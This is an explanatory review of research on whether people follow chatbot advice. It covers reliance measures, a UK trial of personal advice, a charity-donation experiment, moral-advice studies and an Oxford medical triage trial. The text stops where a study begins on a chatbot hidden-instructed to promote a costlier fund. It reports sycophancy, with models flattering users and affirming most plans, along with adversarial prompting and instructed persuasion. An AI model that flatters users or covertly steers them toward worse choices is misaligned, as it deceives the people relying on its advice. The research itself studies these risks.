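# How users decide whether to accept or reject a chatbot's advice, and what extreme replies drawn out by prompting show

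## What it means to accept a chatbot's advice, and how it is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are computer programs that answer written questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from a very large body of text how to produce more of it. People go to them for advice as well as for facts. By 2025 more than 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and most of their messages asked for information or practical guidance, according to figures cited by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

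Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may keep part of her deposit to repaint the flat after three years of ordinary wear. The chatbot replies that he may not, and that she should write to him and ask for the full deposit. She can accept the reply and send the letter, reject it and let the money go, or first check it against the tenancy agreement or with a housing charity. Checking postpones the decision to accept or reject and, if done well, gives her better grounds for it.

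Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of experiments on false chatbot answers, point out that a user may suspect an answer and act on it anyway, reject it without having found any error, or check it and miss the error. Nearly all the experiments they reviewed measured whether people acted on the answer. Far fewer directly measured whether people had doubted or checked it, so there is much more evidence about accepting and rejecting answers than about doubting and checking them.

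### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that one can depend on a chatbot's answer. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the answer, whatever one's attitude. The tenant may think poorly of chatbots and still send the letter because she has no time to find a lawyer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons, apart from trust, that people rely on a system. People can also think well of advice without acting on it. Participants in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) thought better of the AI's advice than of a person's, yet the AI's advice did not change how much they gave to charity.

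Surveys of how much people trust AI are weak evidence of how many follow its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured people's decisions with AI help. Twenty of them also collected ratings of things like confidence, trust or usefulness. Raees and Papangelis conclude that such ratings do not necessarily show whether people follow advice when it is right and refuse it when it is wrong. A user can rate a system highly simply because it tends to agree with her.

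### The judge-advisor experiment

To measure reliance, a researcher has to know what the person would have decided without the advice. Psychologists have long used the judge-advisor experiment for this. The participant (the "judge") gives a first estimate, sees one from an "advisor" (a person, a group or an algorithm), and then gives a final estimate. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, reviewed 143 articles and found laboratory experiments in about four-fifths of them. In a typical experiment, unlike most decisions about a deposit or a diagnosis, the participant never meets the advisor, decides within minutes and can earn a small payment for accuracy.

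The standard measure of reliance in these experiments is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone guesses that a repair will cost 100 pounds, a chatbot estimates 160, and the person settles on 130. The person has moved 30 of the 60 pounds between their guess and the advice, so the weight they gave the advice is 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5. The weight would be 0 if they had stayed at 100 and 1 if they had adopted 160.

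The formula has some awkward cases. A person who ends at 175 has gone past the advice and scores 1.25, while one who drops to 70 has moved away from it and scores −0.5. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, changed values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. Some studies, such as *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, use absolute distances instead, so the person who moved from 100 to 70 scores 0.5, the same as someone who moved halfway towards the advice. If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero and gives no score. This problem is worse with yes-or-no questions.

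How much weight should advice get? If two estimates are independent and about equally good, averaging them usually beats either one, because their errors partly cancel. That makes 0.5 the usual benchmark. For a better advisor the figure is higher. When neither source leans consistently high or low, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

best weight = u² ÷ (u² + a²)

where u is the typical size of the user's error and a that of the advisor's. An advisor whose errors are typically half as large as the user's deserves a weight of 0.8.

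People usually give advice less weight than the benchmark. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description of the advisor suggested it was poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. The description was the only factor that independently predicted the overall weight, but it mattered less than one might expect, since people moved about a third of the way even when they had reason to think the advisor poor. In the pension experiment *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), most participants likewise moved in the direction the AI recommended but kept considerable weight on their first judgement.

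Earlier research found both an aversion to algorithmic advice and a preference for it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less willing to bet on it, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. Participants in a study by Logg and colleagues, who had seen no mistakes, gave the same estimate of a stranger's body weight a weight of 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to other people. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies, found that people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, and were averse to it otherwise. This suggests that people would hesitate to follow a chatbot's advice about their private lives, but most participants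 in a British trial, discussed in the next section, did follow it.

### Agreement, switching and the two kinds of mistake

Many questions, such as whether a landlord may keep the money, have no scale along which a user's answer can move. The obvious measure for these questions is how often the user's final answer matches the chatbot's, but the two may match only because the user already had that answer before seeing the advice.

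In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) had participants answer logic questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer and let them change their own. Besides agreement, they report the "switch fraction", which is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant switched to the AI's answer.

Suppose Anna and Ben each answer 20 questions and end up agreeing with the AI on 17, an agreement rate of 85%. Anna agreed with it on 14 at first and switched to its answer on 3 of the other 6, so her switch fraction is 50%. Ben agreed on 17 at first and never switched, so his is zero.

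That still leaves open whether Anna was wise to switch. For this one needs to know whether the advice was right, which gives four outcomes:

| | User accepts the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers usually report the two possible mistakes, accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice, as separate rates. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for instance, defines overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that users switched to, and underreliance as the share of its right answers that they did not switch to.

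A user's score alone may not show either rate. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 75 right. A user who accepts every answer also gets 75 right, even without reading the questions. Her underreliance is zero and her overreliance is 100%, since she accepted all 25 wrong answers. A second user rejects 15 of the 25 wrong answers and only 5 of the 75 right ones. He scores 70 + 15 = 85, ten points more than the first user, because he used judgement in deciding which answers to reject.

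A third user is more suspicious. She rejects 20 of the 25 wrong answers, more than the second user did, but also 25 of the 75 right ones. Her score is 50 + 20 = 70. She can tell good answers from bad to some degree, since she rejects 80% of the bad and 33% of the good, but she would have scored higher by accepting everything. The more often a model is right, the more a habit of rejecting its answers lowers the user's score. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) includes this comparison in its method by calculating what a person would have earned by always following the AI or always following the human.

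The two-by-two table ignores the user's first answer, so if user and chatbot make the same mistake independently, it records overreliance even though the advice changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis describe a stricter method, which they trace to work by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023. It uses only cases where either the user's first answer or the chatbot's advice was right, but not both. It measures how often users who began wrong switched to the right answer, and how often users who began right kept theirs. Of the 22 papers in Raees and Papangelis's review, ten use this method and ten use the older one, so overreliance figures from different papers may not measure the same thing.

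### Applying the method to conversation

Most of these experiments showed people a number or a label, whereas a chatbot argues for its answer and replies to objections. Jones and colleagues adapted the judge-advisor method to conversations with a chatbot. Their participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each, and then answered those five again. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never.

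When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and on the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, so participants could not tell from the conversation alone which chatbot was wrong. The choice of questions probably matters here, because people are easy to persuade when they know little about the subject. The researchers picked hard questions with two options each, and students in a preliminary test got 47% right, about what they would get by guessing. When participants were already very confident in their own answer, the chatbot was more persuasive if it argued for the truth, so someone who knows the subject may be harder to mislead than these figures suggest.

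Ordinary advice is even harder to score. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a chatbot may argue for both options or recommend neither, and that a user may adopt its reasoning but ignore its recommendation. Whether that user has "accepted" the advice depends on how acceptance is defined. Decisions such as whether to leave a job or a partner also have no known correct answer. The researchers suggest judging such cases by their outcomes, if necessary days or weeks later. This is sensible but takes much more work than scoring a quiz, and the firmest results so far concern questions with known answers.

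### Why the reply depends on the conversation

The advice itself can also vary, which is a further complication. A language model writes its reply one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it calculates how likely each possible next piece is from all the text so far, and the program picks one. The text the model receives before it replies, called the context, includes the earlier turns of the conversation and usually a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company running the chatbot that the user does not normally see.

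A tenant who writes "my landlord is cheating me, isn't he?" gives the chatbot a different context than one who asks what a landlord may deduct, so the two may get different replies even though the same law applies to both.

Training on human approval also biases a model's replies. After a model has learned from text, companies commonly have people rate or compare its replies, then adjust it to make the kinds of replies people preferred more likely. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that raters often favour confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct, and that this kind of training can increase sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or give way to the user beyond what the evidence supports.

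Chance also affects the reply, because the program usually doesn't pick the most likely piece of text every time. If a model gives "yes" a 70% chance of opening the reply and "no" a 30% chance, about three in ten new conversations will get the "no". The opening then becomes part of the context, and the rest of the reply tends to justify it. As a result, two people can ask the same chatbot the same question and get well-argued but opposite advice.

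Someone who wants a striking reply from a chatbot can use adversarial prompting, which means wording a conversation to draw out a reply the model would not ordinarily give, for example by assigning it a character or leading it there over many turns. A screenshot of the last exchange leaves out the earlier turns, the system prompt and the number of previous attempts. To judge whether a published reply is typical of a chatbot, a reader needs the whole conversation and, preferably, the results of asking again.

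## Personal and moral decisions in a British trial and a donation experiment

Personal decisions seldom have a known right answer, so researchers ask people afterwards what they did, or give them real money and watch how they use it. The two methods have produced results that seem to conflict. In a large British trial, three-quarters of participants said they had followed a chatbot's advice about their own lives. In a donation experiment published a year later, people who had consulted a chatbot gave about as much as those who had consulted nobody.

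### The British trial

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. In July 2025, the researchers recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, through an online panel. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about that topic. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, one of the most popular models at the time.

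Eight of the groups discussed a personal problem, each with a chatbot whose system prompt had a different combination of three features. The prompt contained either detailed safety instructions, such as checking whether a suggestion might be unsuitable for the person, or only a brief one. It either asked for specific, practical suggestions or allowed general ones. It also either included or left out the participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers. The ninth group, the control, talked to the chatbot about a hobby or interest.

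Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants reported whether they had followed the advice. In the eight advice groups, 75.6% said they had, compared with 59.5% in the control group, a difference of 16 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 22).

Of the three features, only personal information had a reliable effect. It raised the rate at which people reported following advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, but the interval for the increase runs from 0.2 to 8 points, so the true effect may be close to nothing. Chatbots with this information did not give more suggestions per message than those without it. Luettgau and colleagues think their suggestions suited people's circumstances better.

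A later trial at Google DeepMind complicates this finding. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a summary of a survey they had filled in, and a third group's received neither. After the first day, both groups with personalised chatbots reported taking up less of the advice than the third group did. Reported uptake then rose in all three groups, and by the last day the gap had narrowed considerably. The wording of the system prompt may explain the early difference, because on the first day the first group's chatbot had an instruction to personalise but no earlier conversations to draw on. We still cannot assume that a chatbot's advice becomes more welcome whenever it knows more about the user.

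### Which advice people followed, and who followed it

Participants with the most severe problems were the least likely to say they had followed the chatbot's advice, but 62% of them still said they had. Reported following was highest for problems of middling severity. Luettgau and colleagues measured severity by combining each participant's own rating with one GPT-4o made from the transcript.

The researchers also used GPT-4o to rate the stakes of the main suggestion in each conversation, based on how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was. Stakes had no detectable effect on whether participants followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users do not adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. This goes slightly beyond their evidence, because the estimate leaned towards less following at higher stakes, with an interval that only just included zero,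 and most participants discussed low-stakes matters.

A high rate of following a chatbot's advice can be appropriate, since the sensible advice for a severe problem is often to see a doctor. The severity of a problem was only weakly correlated with the stakes of the suggestion in the trial (0.18), so severe problems did not usually lead to drastic suggestions. Whether people followed too much advice depends on how good the advice was, which the trial did not measure beyond screening for harm.

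The odds that a religious believer reported following the advice were about 1.6 times those of a non-believer. Younger people and more experienced chatbot users were also more likely to report following it, while gender and education made no detectable difference. In a separate count by actual conversation topic, 73.0% of people who had discussed health reported following the advice, compared with 64.8% of those who had discussed careers.

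After the conversation, participants also rated the advice. Those who found it surprising were more likely to follow it, even after accounting for how firmly they had said they intended to. Ratings of how concrete or safe the advice was showed no such link. This may be because advice that repeats what someone already thinks gives them nothing new to do. People often resist advice that is far from their own view, but suggestions about sleep or a difficult colleague can be unexpected without being extreme.

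The overall sycophancy score for the transcripts had no detectable link with whether users followed the chatbot's advice. When the researchers then looked at the score's components separately, they found that users were more likely to follow advice when the chatbot had flattered them or seemed to seek their approval. The researchers had not planned this analysis and did not deliberately vary flattery. People eager to change may both receive more praise from a chatbot and be more willing to act, so the link is little more than a reason to look at experiments that do vary agreement and praise.

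### No lasting gain in well-being

Participants filled in questionnaires on mood, health, sleep and social life before the conversation, right after it and at the follow-up. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than people who had talked about a hobby. By the follow-up the difference had gone, and both groups were roughly back to their starting scores. People whose chatbot had access to personal information scored slightly better at the follow-up than the other advice groups, but no better than the control group.

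People who said they had followed the advice improved more than people who said they had not, but this gap was if anything larger in the control group. Following a suggestion about a hobby is unlikely to help someone more than following one about their marriage, so the gap is weak evidence that the advice worked. More likely, people who are ready to make changes both act on suggestions and feel better over the next few weeks, or people who like to give encouraging answers do so both about following the advice and about how they feel.

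Harm to a few people might not show up in the averages, so Luettgau and colleagues also checked individual scores on short questionnaires for depression and anxiety. Between 6% and 8% of participants got noticeably worse, and the rate was similar in every group. But every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot compare chatbot advice with no chatbot or with advice from a friend.

### How much the 75.6% can bear

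The figure is based on participants' own reports, and nobody checked whether they had booked the appointment or spoken to the manager. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that people may misremember what they did or give the answer they think the researchers want.

The control group's chatbot had no instruction to give advice, but it still made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, and 59.5% of its users later said they had followed them. Most of the headline rate would therefore probably have appeared without any discussion of a personal problem. The 16-point difference between the groups is a better measure of what personal advice added, although people may remember and report trying a new recipe differently from confronting a brother.

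There is also no record of what participants meant to do before they talked to the chatbot. Suppose a woman already plans to take up running, the chatbot suggests running three times a week, and she goes twice in a fortnight. She can honestly report that she followed the advice, although she might have done the same without it. Without the kind of first answer that judge-advisor experiments record, researchers can't calculate a weight of advice.

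The chatbot in the trial was also safer than an ordinary one. A second model screened every reply and had GPT-4o write a new one whenever it detected potential harm. When the researchers reviewed the flagged replies, they judged 0.09% of all replies to be potentially harmful. Without the screen, 22 participants, or about 1%, would have seen at least one. That rate depends on a contestable standard, because the professionals who rated examples for training the screening model often disagreed about how harmful a piece of advice was. The trial also cannot show whether people would have rejected harmful advice, since nobody received the replies that the screen caught.

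The model was a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and each person talked to it once. Newer models may differ in what they advise and how, and a chatbot with access to hundreds of earlier conversations has far more information about its user than this one did. The trial is good evidence that people in Britain were willing to act on a chatbot's suggestions about their private lives, or at least to say so, but much weaker evidence of how much the chatbot changed what they did.

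### Dividing £97 with a charity

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* comes closer to measuring that change. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided beforehand how to split the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. They randomly assigned participants to discuss the choice with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or to decide without advice. Before the discussion, people with an advisor gave a provisional split, and the researchers told them truthfully whether they would be talking to a person or a model.

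| Source of advice | Average donation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.8 | £21.9 to £29.7 |
| Another participant | £28.3 | £24.5 to £32.2 |
| Nobody | £30.4 | £26.2 to £34.5 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but a small experiment can easily miss an effect. The researchers therefore also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here a value of 5 means that the results were five times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did. The value was 5.21 for the comparison between the model and the human advisor, and 5.92 for the human advisor and no advisor, which is moderate evidence of no difference. It was 2.37 for the model and no advisor, which is weak evidence.

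The comparison between the model group and the group without advice matters most here, and it does not rule out a modest effect. Calculated from the published figures, the difference in donations is probably between £10 less and £1 more for the model group. If the model changed donations, it more likely lowered them than raised them.

Participants nevertheless thought much better of the model than of the human advisors. On a seven-point scale, they rated its trustworthiness 5.64 on average, against 4.35 for the humans, and they found its advice more convincing, by 5.01 to 3.45. The humans were weak competition, since they were other members of the online panel and wrote about 65 words per conversation. The model wrote 525, shared more facts about the charity and gave reasons for its suggestions far more often. Only 64% of the people with a human advisor believed they were talking to a human,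 but the main results stayed the same when the researchers included only those who did.

One reason people could find the advice convincing and then not act on it is that it often didn't suggest a change. The researchers used another model to classify the transcripts and found that 87% of the model advisors affirmed what the participant was doing or planning, either openly or by building on it, compared with 47% of the human advisors. Open challenges were rare, at 0% for the model advisors and 3% for the humans. Someone who plans to give £20 and is told that this is a thoughtful choice may well find the advice convincing and still give £20.

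Going by the published statistics, the provisional amounts people named before the conversation explain roughly two-thirds of the variation in final donations, which fits this account. A few people changed their minds drastically, including one who cut the donation by £96 after talking to the model and another who raised it by £72 after talking to a human. Increases and decreases partly cancel out in a group average, so the average can stay the same even when individuals change their donations.

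### The same model alone and in conversation

The researchers also had ChatGPT-5.5 make the donation decision itself, with no participant to advise. In all 20 runs, it gave the whole £97 to the charity. Anyone who saw only those runs would expect it to press people to give everything away.

In conversation, the model named an amount 63.9% of the time. The average was £36.7, almost the same as the £35.9 that human advisors suggested when they named one. The human advisors belonged to the same panel as the people they advised, so it is unsurprising that they had similar ideas about a reasonable gift. But the model had shown a very different preference when asked alone, and according to the researchers it arrived at a similar figure by accommodating the user's point of view.

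The amounts differ because the direct question mentioned only a sum of money and a charity, while the conversation added a person who had their own wishes and might need the money. Neither the £97 nor the £36.7 is the model's "real" opinion in the sense that someone could predict the other figure from it. A model's stated views on other subjects also depend on how people ask for them. A chatbot's advice may therefore contain much of the user's own view, supported by better arguments.

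### Moral advice with good reasons, bad reasons and none

In the donation experiment, the model could adapt to the participant. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) fixed the direction of the advice, which makes its influence easier to see. They wanted to know whether people who change their minds have weighed the reasons in the advice or have deferred, meaning they accepted a view because the advisor recommended it.

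The dilemmas were small and everyday. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote one short passage in favour of keeping the promise and another in favour of taking the money. In the first study, 189 people each read six dilemmas, with advice that was either always generous or always selfish, and marked on a 100-point scale what the person ought to do. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read generous advice. Half of the participants believed that the advice came from a philosopher with a doctorate rather than from ChatGPT. They rated him as more reliable, but his advice did not influence them detectably more.

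In the second study, 490 people first asked the advisor questions of their own. The researchers had instructed the model to give half of them useless answers. It recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant to one person who asked about lazy teammates. This group rated the advisor as very poor. All participants then read competent advice on a dilemma they had already answered. Those who had seen useless answers moved about as far towards the advice as those who had seen good ones, so participants judged the latest reply largely on its own.

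In the third study, Landes and colleagues gave all 663 participants a recommendation to take the selfish option but varied the reasons for it. One version gave sensible arguments, another only restated the dilemma, and a third made absurd claims, such as that laptops can become sentient and feel undervalued at $200. The recommendation without arguments shifted answers about 7 points towards the selfish option, and sensible arguments shifted them no further. The absurd version shifted answers about 7 points the other way.

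Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that "seems good enough", meaning that they check it for obvious faults and, if they find none, give weight to the recommendation without examining the arguments for it. The evidence for this is only suggestive. The test could have missed a small benefit from good reasons, and the researchers had not predicted the backfire. The version without arguments also repeated that the laptop would sell for $100 more online, which is most of the case for selling it there. But if people do check advice this way, the check protects them only against obvious nonsense, such as the sentient laptop, and not against plausible mistakes.

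Trust and influence also differed in *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), which covered 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human moral advisors more than AI ones, but still tended to adjust their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to duties rather than to the best overall outcome. The donation experiment found the opposite pattern, with high trust and no measured influence.

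### How people can follow advice that changes nothing

A high share of people can report following a chatbot's advice even when the advice has no measured effect. For example, 100 employees might be wondering whether to ask for a pay rise, with 60 inclined to ask and 40 inclined to wait. If their chatbot encourages each of them to do what they were already inclined to do, and they all do it, then all 100 can truthfully say they followed its advice. But the same 60 people would have asked without the chatbot, so its advice had no effect.

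If a blunter chatbot tells the same 100 people to ask, 70 might do so, including the 60 who would have asked anyway. The rate of following drops to 70%, but this chatbot has more influence than the first because it leads ten people to do something they would not otherwise have done.

The British trial measured roughly the share of people who said their actions matched the advice. The donation experiment measured roughly how much the advice changed what people did. These two quantities can differ greatly when a chatbot mostly affirms people's plans, as ChatGPT-5.5 did. The size of the difference in the British trial is unknown because the trial had no group of people with similar problems who received no advice about them.

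Other differences between the experiments probably widened the gap. A 20-minute conversation about someone's health may contain a dozen suggestions, and a person who has acted on one of them can reasonably say they followed the advice. A donation is a single figure, and raising it costs the giver money. Answers to the moral dilemmas of Landes and colleagues were even easier to change, since participants were only marking a scale about someone else's laptop and had nothing to lose.

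A conversation with a model can change behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which models were instructed to persuade people to sign real petitions that required a name and an email address. In the first experiment, these people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted to a model about something neutral, and in the second they were 19.7 points more likely. The effect on donations was smaller. In the first experiment, they gave 8 pence more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition. The approaches that changed opinions most did not change behaviour most, which is another reason to doubt that a convincing conversation leads to action.

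*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI with such instructions was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations for Save the Children. ChatGPT-5.5 had no such goal in the £97 experiment. Its system prompt described the decision and asked it to stay on the subject, and it mostly went along with the person it was advising.

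## Advice with a right answer in medicine and investment

Some requests for advice have a right answer. Doctors can agree that a set of symptoms calls for an ambulance, and arithmetic can show that one investment will pay more than another whatever the market does. Researchers can use such questions to test whether people who consulted a chatbot reached the right answer, which neither the British trial nor the donation experiment could show. In a medical trial at Oxford, chatbots that did well when tested alone were little help to the people using them. In an investment experiment, a chatbot instructed to promote the worse of two funds persuaded many people to choose it.

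### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,298 UK adults that ran from August to October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the best thing to do in each. Participants imagined themselves in the scenario and chose between self-care at home, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. They also named all the medical conditions they thought relevant. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that fitted each scenario, and a participant's answer counted as right if it included at least one condition from that list.

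The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used chatbots based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the models the full text of the scenarios and the same two questions directly.

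| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | 47% | about 43% |

The control group's 47% comes from a German news report on the trial, heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. People with a chatbot were significantly worse at naming a condition than people without one. The groups did not differ detectably in choosing what to do. All of them did better than the 20% expected from guessing, but most people chose wrongly, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

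The models were much better at naming conditions than at choosing an action. GPT-4o chose the right action 64.7% of the time and Llama 3 only 48.8%, so someone who always followed Llama 3's choice would have been wrong about half the time. This limited how much better communication could have improved people's decisions.

### One headache and two replies

*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Star, prints two participants' exchanges with GPT-4o about the same scenario. The right answer was emergency care for a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed between the brain and the tissue that covers it.

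One user told GPT-4o that they had a terrible headache, their neck was too stiff to look down and light hurt their eyes. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache. It recommended resting in a dark, quiet room, drinking fluids, perhaps taking a painkiller, and seeing a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse.

The other user wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", had a stiff neck and could not stand the light, and asked what to do. GPT-4o told them to seek immediate medical attention because the symptoms could mean meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

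The first message left out that the headache had come on suddenly, which is an important warning sign of a bleed. The person may have thought "terrible" covered it. A doctor would probably have asked how the headache started, but GPT-4o offered an explanation straight away. The omission doesn't fully excuse that reply, because a bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light is already a reason to consider meningitis.

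Each participant then had to choose one of the five options based on the reply. Someone who followed the first reply would have chosen self-care, the least urgent option. The second reply recommended going to the emergency room or calling the emergency services. The trial listed these as separate options and counted only one as right, so even a participant who fully accepted this good advice still had to choose between them.

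Andrew Bean, the trial's lead author, told The New York Times that very small words make very big differences. The pair of messages illustrates his point, but it cannot show how much of the difference between the replies came from the wording, because a model can reply differently to the same message and each message got only one reply.

### Where the right answer was lost

In the trial, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of scenarios when given the doctors' full text. When participants described the scenarios themselves, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of cases, but at most 34 or 35% of the participants' final answers included one.

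To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly selected conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, and the other nine did not. One trial participant with the gallstones scenario reported an hour of severe stomach pain, and the model suggested indigestion. According to The Star, the participant had left out details, including where the pain was and how often it came, that would probably have led the model to suggest gallstones.

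Participants had the scenario in front of them, so they could not have forgotten these details. The researchers had deliberately mixed the important symptoms with facts about diet, lifestyle and medical history, so people without medical training had to work out what mattered. Some also narrowed the conversation by asking questions like "Could this be related to stress?", which invites a reply about stress.

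The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model focused too much on a single term that was not central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two others, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. One model recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

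The larger loss came after the model had mentioned a right answer. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants listed 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were right, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

Participants would have scored much higher by copying down every condition the chatbot suggested. Wrong conditions weren't penalized, so they would have had a right answer in about 69% of cases, twice their actual rate. The scoring therefore explains some of the gap between people and models. A person who wants an explanation for a pain tends to settle on one or two, while a model asked for all relevant conditions can easily write a longer list. But patients eventually have to narrow the list down, and participants did this badly.

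When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, one said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another had withheld some information and then used it to check the conditions the model suggested. A few noticed that the model had made a mistake and redirected it. These cases show that people without medical training can catch some errors, though 30 conversations are too few to estimate how often they do.

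Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise online that comparing users with models "alone" is somewhat misleading, because people with expertise had probably written the models' questions. Doctors did write the scenarios, and they included everything needed to reach the right answer. The 94.9% is best read as how well the models could do with a complete description of the problem, which people at home seldom provide. Her criticism does not affect the comparison between chatbot users and the control group, because both started from the same text. The control group did at least as well as the chatbot users.

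The participants, who received £2.25 each, were not ill either. They had no symptoms to observe, felt no fear and could not notice pain getting worse. Real patients might describe their problem more carefully or less coherently than the participants did.

### Whether newer models would do better

OpenAI no longer offers the version of GPT-4o that the trial used. A spokesperson told The New York Times that current models are significantly better at answering health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, doubts that better medical knowledge would have made much difference, saying in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that "the problem was interaction with people."

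More follow-up questions from the model could reduce the first loss, from about 95 right answers to 69, because users would not have to volunteer details such as how a headache began. They would help less when a user has to choose among three plausible conditions. A newer model might also help that user by suggesting fewer conditions or making clear which is most likely or most dangerous. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with people to find out.

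Several 2026 studies tested newer models on written cases instead of with human users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 cases in 16 variations each. The service recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but it underestimated the urgency of 52% of all emergencies. It recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that needs immediate hospital treatment. What a user chooses to report still matters with this newer system. In borderline cases, its recommendation often changed, usually towards less urgent care, when the description included a friend or relative who played down the symptoms.

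OpenAI objected that this test did not represent how people really use ChatGPT (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*). *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) likewise argues that some of the measured failures result from how researchers pose the questions.

Results for other kinds of cases are mixed. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o judged the urgency correctly in 42.0% of 112 replies, GPT-5 in 45.5% and the newer GPT-5.4 in 42.9%, but none missed an emergency. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 did best of three models on questions about breathing problems, but all three sometimes underestimated the urgency, particularly in high-risk cases.

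None of these tests measures what happens between a model and a person. Having another model play the patient doesn't seem to be enough either. Bean and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, and the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. Their scores also did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Newer models may well have narrowed the gap that the Oxford trial found, but higher scores on written cases are not evidence that they have.

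### Two funds and a hidden instruction

In the Oxford trial, much depended on how well people described the problem. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) removed that difficulty in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* by giving the chatbot all the relevant facts. In an experiment in April and May 2026, they asked people to choose between two funds that tracked the same fictitious share index and differed only in their fees.

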